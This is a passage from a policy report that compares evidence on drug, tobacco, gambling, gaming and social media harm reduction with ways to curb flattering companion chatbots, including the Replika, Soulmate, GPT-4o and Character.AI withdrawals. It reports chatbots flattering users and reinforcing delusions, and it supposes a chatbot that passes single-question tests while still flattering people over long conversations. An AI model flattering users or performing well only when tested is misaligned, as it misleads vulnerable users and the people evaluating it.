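Pierce and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Compared with settled methadone or buprenorphine treatment, fatal poisoning was 3.6 times as common in the four weeks after leaving that treatment. It was six times as common after leaving residential care, where patients typically come off opioids altogether, though this figure rests on only ten deaths. There was no such increase among people who left psychological support, which provides no opioid to maintain tolerance.

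Some patients, however, were probably struggling before they stopped treatment. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* reports that 14 of 5,182 people died between the second and fifth day after their last dose. Those who died had had little time to lose their tolerance, so some of them may already have gone back to street opioids.

The danger to patients of stopping opioids suddenly does not carry over directly to other products, because a chatbot user has no physical tolerance to lose. Most of these patients also dropped out of treatment rather than having it taken away. In *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People*, a study from Ontario, fewer than one in ten patients who stopped had first reduced their dose gradually.

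A closer parallel is a patient whose doctor reduces a long-standing painkiller prescription. In a 2021 study in *JAMA*, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues examined the records of 113,618 Americans on stable, fairly high doses of opioids. After a dose reduction, patients had mental health crises, such as severe depression or a suicide attempt, about twice as often as patients whose doses stayed the same. Lost tolerance cannot easily explain those crises, though some doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already struggling.

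It is therefore reasonable to worry about suddenly removing anything people rely on to cope, even if it isn't a drug. A planned ending isn't necessarily safe either. Pierce and colleagues found no clear difference in later poisoning deaths between patients who completed treatment and those who dropped out. Phasing out a chatbot gradually may also be unsafe if its users have nothing to replace it.

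Most of the harm of stopping treatment, however, comes after the first month, in the months and years that people spend without it. Chaillon and colleagues estimate that removing the extra risk in that first month would have prevented only about 3% of deaths in the group they studied.

### Supervised consumption and naloxone

At a supervised consumption site, people inject drugs they have bought elsewhere while staff watch for overdoses and treat them with oxygen or an antidote. After Vancouver opened one in 2003, fatal overdoses within 500 metres fell by 35%, compared with 9% in the rest of the city, according to a 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Brandon Marshall and colleagues.

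Tonin and colleagues describe two reviews of such sites. In the more recent one, four of five studies found fewer overdose deaths or injuries, and six of seven found that more people entered drug treatment. Crime and public nuisance mostly stayed the same. Tonin and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the studies were observational and measured different outcomes. A site cannot help people who inject elsewhere, so even a very good one may barely change a city's death rate.

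Naloxone is the usual antidote to an opioid overdose. It pushes opioids off the receptors in the brain that slow breathing, and often revives someone within minutes. Because people who have overdosed can't give it to themselves, programmes give kits to drug users and their friends and families.

One review that Tonin and colleagues cite found that people survived after 96% of 2,336 uses of these kits. Many would have survived anyway, so the share of lives saved is lower. A 2013 study in *The BMJ* by Alexander Walley and colleagues provides better evidence. It compared 19 Massachusetts communities as they introduced naloxone training at different times. Overdose death rates were 27% lower in communities that had trained a modest number of people and 46% lower in those that had trained more than 100 per 100,000 residents.

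The HEALing Communities Study, a large randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, had less encouraging results. It helped American communities to expand naloxone distribution, opioid agonist treatment and safer prescribing. Their overdose death rate was 9% lower than that of the communities still waiting for help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the pandemic had disrupted the work, and most of the planned measures had not started when the year of measurement began. The trial is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to expand these services quickly than about whether naloxone works.

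### Did naloxone and needle exchanges encourage drug use?

If naloxone makes an overdose less likely to kill, people may take more opioids or stronger ones. Economists have looked for this risk compensation by comparing American states that expanded access to naloxone at different times.

Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee reported in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2022 that naloxone laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no fall in deaths. But emergency visits could rise even if nobody took more drugs, because someone who would have died at home may now survive and go to hospital. Doleac and Mukherjee point out that survivors may also go on using opioids and stealing to pay for them, which would be a result of saving their lives rather than of risk compensation.

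The lack of a fall in deaths is more worrying, but other researchers did find one. In a 2019 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell separated strong naloxone laws from weak ones. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, fatal overdoses eventually fell by about a third. Weaker laws made little difference, perhaps because they led to few extra kits being distributed. Fentanyl was also spreading at the time, which makes comparisons between states uncertain, as it did for decriminalisation in Oregon.

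Studies that follow individual drug users have generally found no risk compensation. Jermaine Jones and colleagues, for example, tracked heroin users in New York after naloxone training and found no increase in their drug use. This result is reassuring about people who attend such training, but it doesn't cover anyone who started taking opioids because overdoses seemed less dangerous.

New syringe exchanges may have increased opioid-related deaths. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Analisa Packham compared American counties that opened an exchange with others that did not. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18% where exchanges opened, but opioid-related deaths rose, especially in poor and rural areas.

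One reply is that counties tend to open exchanges when their drug problem is getting worse, so deaths might have risen anyway. Fentanyl also arrived during this period. Older research found little sign that exchanges encourage injecting, and one review that Tonin and colleagues cite found that people who attended them injected slightly less. But that evidence mostly predates fentanyl, which makes each additional injection far more dangerous. An increase in injecting too small for older studies to detect could now kill people. Packham's result is a good reason to supply naloxone and treatment along with needles, but it is too uncertain to justify closing exchanges that prevent HIV.

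### E-cigarettes for quitting smoking

The British psychiatrist Michael Russell wrote in 1976 that "people smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar." Nicotine is addictive, but the smoke from burning tobacco causes nearly all of the cancer and lung disease. An e-cigarette, or vape, provides nicotine without the smoke. Unlike a nicotine patch, it also lets smokers keep the habit of holding something and inhaling.

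The January 2025 edition of a Cochrane review by Nicola Lindson, Jamie Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues covers 90 studies of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. In trials comparing nicotine e-cigarettes with patches, gum or other nicotine replacement, people given e-cigarettes were 59% more likely to quit smoking for at least six months. That amounts to about four extra quitters for every 100 people who try, though most people in both groups kept smoking.

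Smokers who quit with e-cigarettes often keep vaping. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 British smokers to e-cigarettes or nicotine replacement. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 10% of the nicotine replacement group. But 80% of the quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while only 9% of those in the other group were still using nicotine replacement. This will disappoint anyone who wants to end nicotine addiction, but it is mostly a success by the standard of harm reduction. Nobody yet knows the effects of vaping for 40 years.

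The main drawback is that teenagers vape too. Those who do are more likely to smoke later, but they may be the ones who would have smoked anyway. In national surveys of American high school students, vaping in the past month rose to 27.5% in 2019, while smoking fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 1.7% in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that vaping has led large numbers of teenagers to smoke. But some teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine did become addicted to it, and flavour bans aim to protect them.

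Russell distinguished the nicotine people smoke for from the tar that kills them. By that distinction, a less flattering chatbot is like an e-cigarette if people use it for company, because they still get what they came for with less of the harm. If they come for the flattery itself, it is more like a cigarette without nicotine.

### How tobacco companies used harm reduction

Tobacco companies sold supposedly safer cigarettes long before e-cigarettes existed. When studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies promoted filters, including one in Kent cigarettes that contained asbestos. "Light" and "low-tar" cigarettes followed, many with tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke, so testing machines measured less tar.

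But smokers, unlike the machines, took bigger puffs, smoked more cigarettes or covered the holes with their fingers or lips to get their usual nicotine. This was an unusually direct form of risk compensation, because smokers undid the safety feature itself. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that decades of changes to cigarette design had brought no meaningful benefit to public health. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had known about this compensation and had still marketed light cigarettes as healthier to keep people from quitting.

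Critics fear that the industry is using e-cigarettes and heated tobacco in the same way. In a 2015 study in *Tobacco Control*, Silvy Peeters and Anna Gilmore analysed internal company documents and concluded that companies had adopted the language of harm reduction partly to regain access to policymakers and scientists. Philip Morris International pledged almost $1 billion in 2017 to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. In 2024 the company earned nearly 40% of its revenue from smoke-free products but also sold about 600 billion cigarettes.

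A company's selfish motive does not make its product harmful, and Hajek's publicly funded trial found that e-cigarettes help smokers quit. But companies that sell both cigarettes and e-cigarettes have a reason to want customers to use both, which does much less for customers' health than switching completely to e-cigarettes. These companies can also cite e-cigarettes when they oppose taxes or rules on cigarettes.

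An AI company has a similar reason to announce that its new chatbot flatters less. Such a claim could be misleading without being false. A chatbot might do well on a standard set of single questions, as light cigarettes did in the testing machine, and still flatter people who push for reassurance over a long conversation. Regulators should therefore rely on independent tests with real users.

### What the successful programmes have in common

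Successful programmes act on a known cause of harm. Blood in a shared syringe carries HIV, and burning tobacco produces tar, so it was fairly clear what to change. Researchers only partly understand how flattery causes harm. When a user describes a quarrel, the damage seems to come from the chatbot endorsing the user's conduct, whatever its tone, but researchers know much less about how a long conversation might feed a delusion.

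Methadone and e-cigarettes are safer substitutes that people are willing to use. Methadone prevents withdrawal and e-cigarettes supply nicotine, while psychological support alone leaves opioid users with nothing to replace heroin. The substitute also has to be safer in ordinary use, which light cigarettes were not.

Wide coverage also matters. Giving someone a few syringes a month does little to prevent hepatitis C, and naloxone helps only if someone nearby has a kit. Coverage should be easier to achieve with chatbots, although each company can reach only its own users.

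Finally, most of the drug programmes bring people into contact with services. For many people who inject, a needle programme is their first contact with health care, and its staff can test them for HIV or arrange methadone. E-cigarettes are an exception, since people can buy them in a shop, but even Hajek's trial gave every participant weekly support for at least four weeks. People who use a companion chatbot don't meet health staff through it, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering still needs a way to get a suicidal or manic user to a person who can help.

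## What do limits on gambling, gaming and social media show?

After Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, gambling and gambling problems fell, and few players seem to have moved to something worse. Limits that gamblers set for themselves have done much less. Rules on when minors may play games, or whether they may have social media accounts, have so far changed little, partly because companies enforced them poorly.

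Gambling, gaming and social media products resemble companion chatbots more than drugs do. A company designs the product, records what each customer does, can change the product centrally, and usually earns more when people use it more.

### Norway's slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in places like grocery shops and bus stations, run by more than 100 private companies. As more people sought treatment for gambling, the government decided to replace these companies with a state-owned monopoly, Norsk Tipping. The companies sued. In July 2006, while the case was in court, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes, and their turnover fell by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*.

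The government won the case and removed the machines in mid-2007. For the next year and a half the country had no legal slot machines, according to the Nordic Welfare Centre. Norsk Tipping then introduced about a fifth as many new machines. Players need a personal card to use them, which lets a central server track their losses and stop them at a fixed limit.

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) analysed phone surveys from 2005 to 2018 of about 28,000 Norwegians. The share who had played slot machines or their replacements in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013. The share who had gambled at all fell less, from 82.1% to 76.3%, because most slot machine players also gambled in other ways.

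Over the same period, the share of the population gambling on foreign websites rose from 3.6% to 4.2%, and the share gambling in bingo halls rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even if all the extra players had come from slot machines, they would make up only about 7% of the people who quit the machines. But the surveys counted people rather than money, so they could have missed a few heavy gamblers who moved large sums online. Response rates were also low, at about 10% in 2010 and 4% in an identical survey in 2020.

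Gambling problems also fell. In a study described by Engebø and colleagues, 1,293 adult slot machine players answered questions before and after the ban, and they gambled less and had fewer problems afterwards. Surveys of teenagers found fewer problem gamblers as soon as the machines stopped taking banknotes. None of these studies had a comparison country, and some people with gambling problems would have recovered anyway.

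The averages hide large differences between players. In telephone interviews by the research institute SINTEF, about half of slot machine players said they had cut down a lot or stopped gambling for money, while the other half said they gambled as much as before or more. In a study of 99 people in treatment for gambling, reported by Science Norway, most patients had played slot machines before the ban, but only a third did afterwards. This shows a change in what patients played, but the number of people needing treatment could have stayed the same.

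Rossow and Hansen reviewed the evidence in *Addiction* in 2016 and concluded that the restrictions reduced spending and probably problem gambling. Most of the drug bans achieved less. One likely reason is that the old machines stood where people did their shopping, and nothing equally convenient replaced them, since few Norwegians had a smartphone in 2007. Today a gambler could open an online casino on a phone, and a user who lost a chatbot could download another just as easily.

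### A legal alternative with loss limits

In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering online casino games with compulsory loss limits, hoping to attract people who were using foreign sites. According to Engebø and colleagues, the share of the population using foreign sites stayed roughly the same, at 4.5% in 2014–2018, although online gambling was growing internationally. But the share playing online casino, bingo and similar games on any site rose from 1.6% to 5.6%.

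Norway's safer games may have kept some people away from foreign sites, but they probably also attracted people who had not played such games before. Cawley and Dragone describe this risk in their model of safer substitutes. Whether total harm fell depends on how much safer the Norwegian games were, which participation figures don't measure.

Norsk Tipping's customers may lose at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month across all games, or 2,000 kroner if they are 18 to 20, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*. Some games have lower limits and compulsory breaks. An adult on an ordinary salary could still get into serious trouble by losing €1,700 every month, so the general limit mainly prevents catastrophic losses.

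The number of problem gamblers then fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in the next survey, and the number at risk from 122,000 to 93,000, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* (2023). Loss limits are unlikely to explain most of the fall, because they were already in place in 2019. Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* links it to the advertising ban, which took effect in 2021. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health also mentions new measures to block payments to foreign gambling sites. Norway seems to have done best when it combined limits on its own games with measures against foreign ones.

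### Compulsory and voluntary limits

Many gambling companies let customers set their own limits. In a 2019 trial in *Frontiers in Psychology*, Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring randomly assigned 4,328 new online gamblers in Finland to either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. The groups did not differ in how much they lost over the next 90 days. Gamblers could choose a limit too high to ever reach, and those who most needed a limit had the least reason to set it low.

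*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* summarises a review by Delfabbro and King, which suggests that compulsory limits may be the only effective kind but warns that heavy gamblers might go to less regulated companies. In a survey of 2,352 online customers of Norsk Tipping, four-fifths liked the compulsory limit and very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching it. However, the survey would not have included people who had left Norsk Tipping altogether because of the limit.

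A limit also works better if it covers every legal seller, because otherwise someone who reaches the limit on one site can open an account on another. *Limit-setting in online gambling*, a European comparison, found that only Finland, Norway and Germany had limits across the whole system. This was fairly easy for Finland and Norway because each had a monopoly that could already identify its customers. Someone who reached a daily limit on one chatbot could likewise switch to another, and preventing this would require companies to share information about who uses their products and for how long.

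### Smaller stakes, slower games and warnings

In a 2005 study in the *Journal of Gambling Studies*, Louise Sharpe and colleagues tested modified slot machines in clubs and hotels in Sydney. People lost less money and played for less time on machines with a maximum bet of A$1 instead of A$10. They also drank and smoked less while playing. Slower reels and a ban on large banknotes made little difference. A banknote ban worked better in Norway, possibly because machines there stopped taking notes of any size.

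In April 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake on roulette and similar games on betting-shop terminals from £100 to £2. Spending on those games fell sharply, but some of it moved to the terminals' slot games, which already had a £2 cap. Betting shops closed for the pandemic less than a year later, so it is hard to tell how the change affected problem gambling.

In 2021, Britain began requiring each spin on online slot machines to last at least 2.5 seconds. In laboratory studies, people generally enjoy slower games less and find it easier to stop, but there is little evidence on whether slowing games down reduces harm over months or years.

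Pop-up messages interrupt people but let them continue. They look effective in a 2021 review by Bjørseth and colleagues in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, which combined 18 studies and found a moderate effect on gambling behaviour, about 0.5 standard deviations. But many of the studies were laboratory experiments, where participants may take more notice of a message or have less reason to keep gambling.

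Results were weaker in a study of real gambling. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported in *Frontiers in Psychology* on an online casino that showed customers a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. With a simple message, 0.67% stopped at once. This doubled to 1.39% with a longer message explaining that few people played so many games and that the chances of winning did not improve with time, but almost 99% of players still carried on.

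Personal feedback may mainly help people who are not yet in trouble. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a system that rated gamblers green, yellow or red by risk. Over 24 weeks, green and yellow players cut their betting more than a comparison group, but red players did not. A break reminder in a chatbot could fail in the same way if the people who talk the longest are the quickest to dismiss it.

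With self-exclusion, gamblers decide once to ban themselves for a fixed period and can't easily reverse that decision. The minimum period on Norsk Tipping's machines is 100 days, according to *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*. In 2019, Sweden introduced a national register that blocks people who sign up from gambling with any licensed company. In a 2020 survey in the *Harm Reduction Journal*, Anders Håkansson and Carolina Henzel found that 38% of people who had used the register had gambled despite excluding themselves, most often at online casinos.

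Some people who sign up for self-exclusion still gamble, but many do stay away. Its greater weakness is that it reaches only people who have already recognised a problem. This would matter even more for flattery, because many people who are flattered think they are getting an objective opinion.

### Who should prevent the harm?

Voluntary tools for gamblers are part of an approach called "responsible gambling". An influential version is the Reno model, which Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer proposed in 2004. Under this model, companies and governments should give people accurate information and help those who get into trouble, but each customer makes the final decision whether to gamble.

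Critics such as the Australian public health researchers Charles Livingstone and Angela Rintoul argue that this approach blames customers for failing to resist machines that companies designed to keep them playing. It also suits the industry, because companies can advertise helplines and voluntary limits without losing much revenue. In Britain, a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. A tool that worked for those customers would therefore be expensive for the company offering it.

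*‘Playing to extinction’*, a critique of the industry's role in gambling-related suicide, calls for measures that cover everyone, including a single account that lets people limit their losses across all companies.

The gambling industry and its defenders have three main replies. Most customers gamble without serious harm, so restricting them because of a minority would be unfair. No company can know how much each customer can afford to lose. And strict limits may drive the heaviest gamblers to unlicensed sites that offer no protection.

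The first reply is a fair objection to a low limit for everyone, but a high limit hardly affects the casual player who spends a few kroner on a lottery ticket. The second is a better reason to ask customers about their income than to do nothing. The risk in the third is real, and Norway's experience suggests that it is manageable, though it might be harder to control in a country with hundreds of private gambling companies than in one with a state monopoly.

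The criticism also applies to a chatbot company that keeps the flattery and adds a reminder to take a break, but it is weaker when a tool changes what the customer gets. A setting that turns flattery off is still voluntary, but once someone used it, it would protect them in every later conversation.

### Gaming restrictions in South Korea and China

From November 2011, South Korea blocked children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. so that they would play less and sleep more. Choi and colleagues (2018), in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare teenagers covered by the law with slightly older ones. Internet use fell a little more in the younger group in 2012, but the difference did not last. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Telematics and Informatics*, estimated that the law lengthened sleep by only about a minute and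 a half a night.

Children could easily avoid the law by logging in with a parent's identity number, and they were increasingly playing on phones, which it mostly didn't cover. In 2021, the law also led to an adults-only requirement for Korean players of one version of *Minecraft*, because Microsoft's account system could not block children only at night. The government abolished the curfew at the start of 2022.

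China's limits are stricter. In November 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with none at night. In 2021 it cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

The best study of the first rule is by David Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They used records from games built with Unity, a common software tool, covering more than seven billion hours of play on over two billion Chinese accounts. They found no fall in heavy gaming, which they defined as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. An account was slightly more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule took effect.

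The dataset is too large for chance to explain the result, but it did not include players' ages, so a fall in heavy gaming among minors could be hard to see among the many adults. The data also came from only part of the industry, and large companies that the government watches closely may have enforced the rule better. The study shows that the 2019 rule did not visibly reduce heavy gaming across these games, but it does not test the stricter 2021 rule.

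The evidence on China's limits on gaming by minors comes mainly from company and official figures. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Tencent checks identities and sometimes faces, so much of this fall is probably real. But a child playing on a grandparent's account counts as an adult, and the figure doesn't show whether children slept better or watched videos instead.

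### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A platform that doesn't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Parents cannot give permission for a child under 16 to have an account (*Why Bans Fail*, 2026). Children can still watch anything the platforms show to people without accounts.

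Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked another 300,000 by March, according to official figures in Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These figures don't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child can have several accounts and some children soon opened new ones.

eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of the official evaluation, gives a better idea of what changed. The regulator and its academic partners surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later:

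| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use* | 23.3% | 33.3% |

*Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks.

About seven in ten of the children who had an account at the start still had one three months later. When asked why, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said their account listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

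Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65% said the law had not affected them. This isn't a strong test of whether social media harms children, since most of those surveyed were still using it. The survey also had no comparison group, so some changes, like the rise in messaging, might have happened anyway as the children got older.

*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, was also limited by weak enforcement but made a better comparison. It followed 408 teenagers and compared those just under 16 with those just over. Teenagers so close in age should be much alike, so a sudden difference in social media use at the age limit would suggest that the law caused it.

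The researchers found no clear difference, but only 87 teenagers were close enough in age to the limit for the main comparison of daily use. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is compatible with almost any effect, including a large one.

The simpler figures are, at best, weak evidence of a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, but the older group's use may have changed for other reasons. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and some had borrowed someone else's.

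Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, held focus groups with 15 people aged 12 to 16. The participants mostly saw the ban as unfair and ineffective, and had learned from the checks themselves how to get past them. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the fall in parents' awareness suggests one risk of evasion, that a child who is secretly on Instagram may be less willing to tell a parent when something goes wrong there.

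Neither study found that children were turning to chatbots instead. The eSafety Commissioner found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. In Barnes and colleagues' study, more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions than said they were using them more. This could change if platforms start enforcing the age limit properly, because so far few children have had to look for a replacement.

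The law may also work slowly, by changing what children expect of each other. The share of children who said most others their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. Parents felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If these changes continue, the law may do more for children who are now eight than for 15-year-olds who already have accounts.

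Better enforcement could also help. The government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the High Court began hearing two challenges to the law in November, including one from Reddit.

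Barnes and colleagues mention that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks became compulsory. Subscriptions to some VPNs surged at the same time, and visits through them may not count as British, so the true fall was probably smaller. Still, age checks can evidently have a larger effect than Australia's did in their first three months.

### Which measures have the best evidence?

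The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harm. A measure can rank low because good studies found little benefit or because nobody has tested it properly.

| Measure | Strength of evidence that it helps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing slot machines and bringing back fewer, with limits | Fairly strong | Several kinds of study in Norway agree, though none had a comparison country |
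| Lower maximum stakes | Moderate | A field experiment found smaller losses, but long-term effects are unclear |
| Compulsory loss limits | Moderate to weak | They cap the worst losses, but no study separates them from Norway's other measures |
| Self-exclusion | Moderate to weak | It helps some people who sign up, but many gamble anyway |
| Slower games | Weak | The evidence comes mostly from laboratories |
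| Pop-up messages | Weak | In real gambling, about 1% of people stopped at once |
| Age limit for social media | Very weak so far | Early studies cover three months of poor enforcement |
| Night-time and daily gaming limits for minors | Very weak | Large studies found little or no lasting change |
| Prompts to set a voluntary limit | Very weak | A large randomised trial found no effect on losses |

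The measures near the top mostly change the product for everyone, while those near the bottom depend on the customer's cooperation or are easy to evade. A product rule against flattery would belong near the top, though flattery is much harder to measure than the size of a bet.

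## What happened when companion chatbots were withdrawn from users?

Many users have grieved when a companion chatbot disappeared or changed, and posts expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts have become more common in the days afterward. Almost all the evidence covers only the first weeks after the loss or change. No published study has followed the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI in November 2025, so nobody knows whether that ban left them better or worse off.

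### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika gives each user a single AI companion, and roughly half of its users treated theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italians' data at once, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

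Luka responded by tightening its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for paying adults worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February switch back to the old version.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. The share of posts that mentioned a mental health problem rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts), and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

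The software that sorted these posts made many mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as concerning serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned such problems, though in 32 of those the user blamed the change to Replika. Upset people also had more reason to post, so the figures don't show what share of users became unwell.

Replika's users could still talk to their companions, so this was a change to the product rather than a ban, but many experienced it as a loss. The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold towards them. The users' expected mourning was 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 if the update changed nothing and 39 if it made their companion cold but they could switch back.

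A rule against flattery could cause some of the same distress. It would probably cause less, because a chatbot that asks how a user's sister felt about a cancelled dinner is not rejecting the user. But nobody has tested this, and a clumsy update could make a companion colder as well as more honest.

### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down in September 2023 after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, put open-ended questions to 58 users in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, as Banks (2024) reports in *Deletion, departure, death*. According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. One user, Mike, told her, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life", as quoted in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions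 Doing to Our Mental Health?*

Most of the 58 users Banks surveyed coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform. This is the clearest evidence so far that users move to a substitute when a companion closes. People who volunteer for a survey about losing a companion are probably more attached than the average user, so the overall share who moved was likely lower. But if the most attached people are also the heaviest users, a large share of the conversations could still have moved. Banks did not compare the safety of the old and new platforms.

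Users have since found other ways to rebuild a lost companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of China's transition to national rules for AI, cites research on people who moved their companions to models running on their own computers, where regulators have little control.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with many devoted users, because the update made it flatter people too much. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

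*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) coded 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made during the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to complain about users' rights (28% against 15%). So some of the anger was about how OpenAI had imposed the change, which a company can handle differently even if it is determined to retire a model.

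The later protest was larger, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice of the retirement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. The reaction may have been stronger because the February removal was final, and the notice also gave people time to organise.

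Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai also found few accounts of users moving to another service, and suggests this was because they saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. That differs from the Soulmate case, where users had no company left to persuade. But #keep4o posts are a poor guide to how many people switched, because anyone who had happily moved to a rival would have little reason to keep posting.

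The protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that share could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

Neither study measured how users' health changed. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the change may have helped some of the people it upset.

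### Character.AI's closure to under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters created by other users. In October 2025 it faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 29 October that, in response, the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It would immediately limit these chats to two hours a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams.

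Lawyers for the families welcomed the decision but doubted that it went far enough. One of them, Meetali Jain, pointed out that the design features that had made teenagers dependent would remain for adults. Some young users were miserable. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that several users called the ban "absolute hell".

The ban also depended on knowing who was under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own system for estimating age with checks by outside companies. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Megan Garcia, the mother of the boy who died, called this meaningless unless the company explained how it would work. Her doubt was reasonable, because *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that teenagers could easily sign up with a false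 age under the earlier rules. None of the research on the closure measures how many teenagers got past the new checks.

There are no good figures on how many users moved to other apps either. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 17 posts, teenagers said they had stopped using the app because its filters had made it too restrictive or boring. Only six mentioned trying similar sites.

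This suggests that a duller product can lead some teenagers to quit rather than switch. But the numbers are small, and the posts end in April 2025, when anyone over 13 could still use Character.AI in most countries. A teenager who has lost all access has more reason to look for another chatbot.

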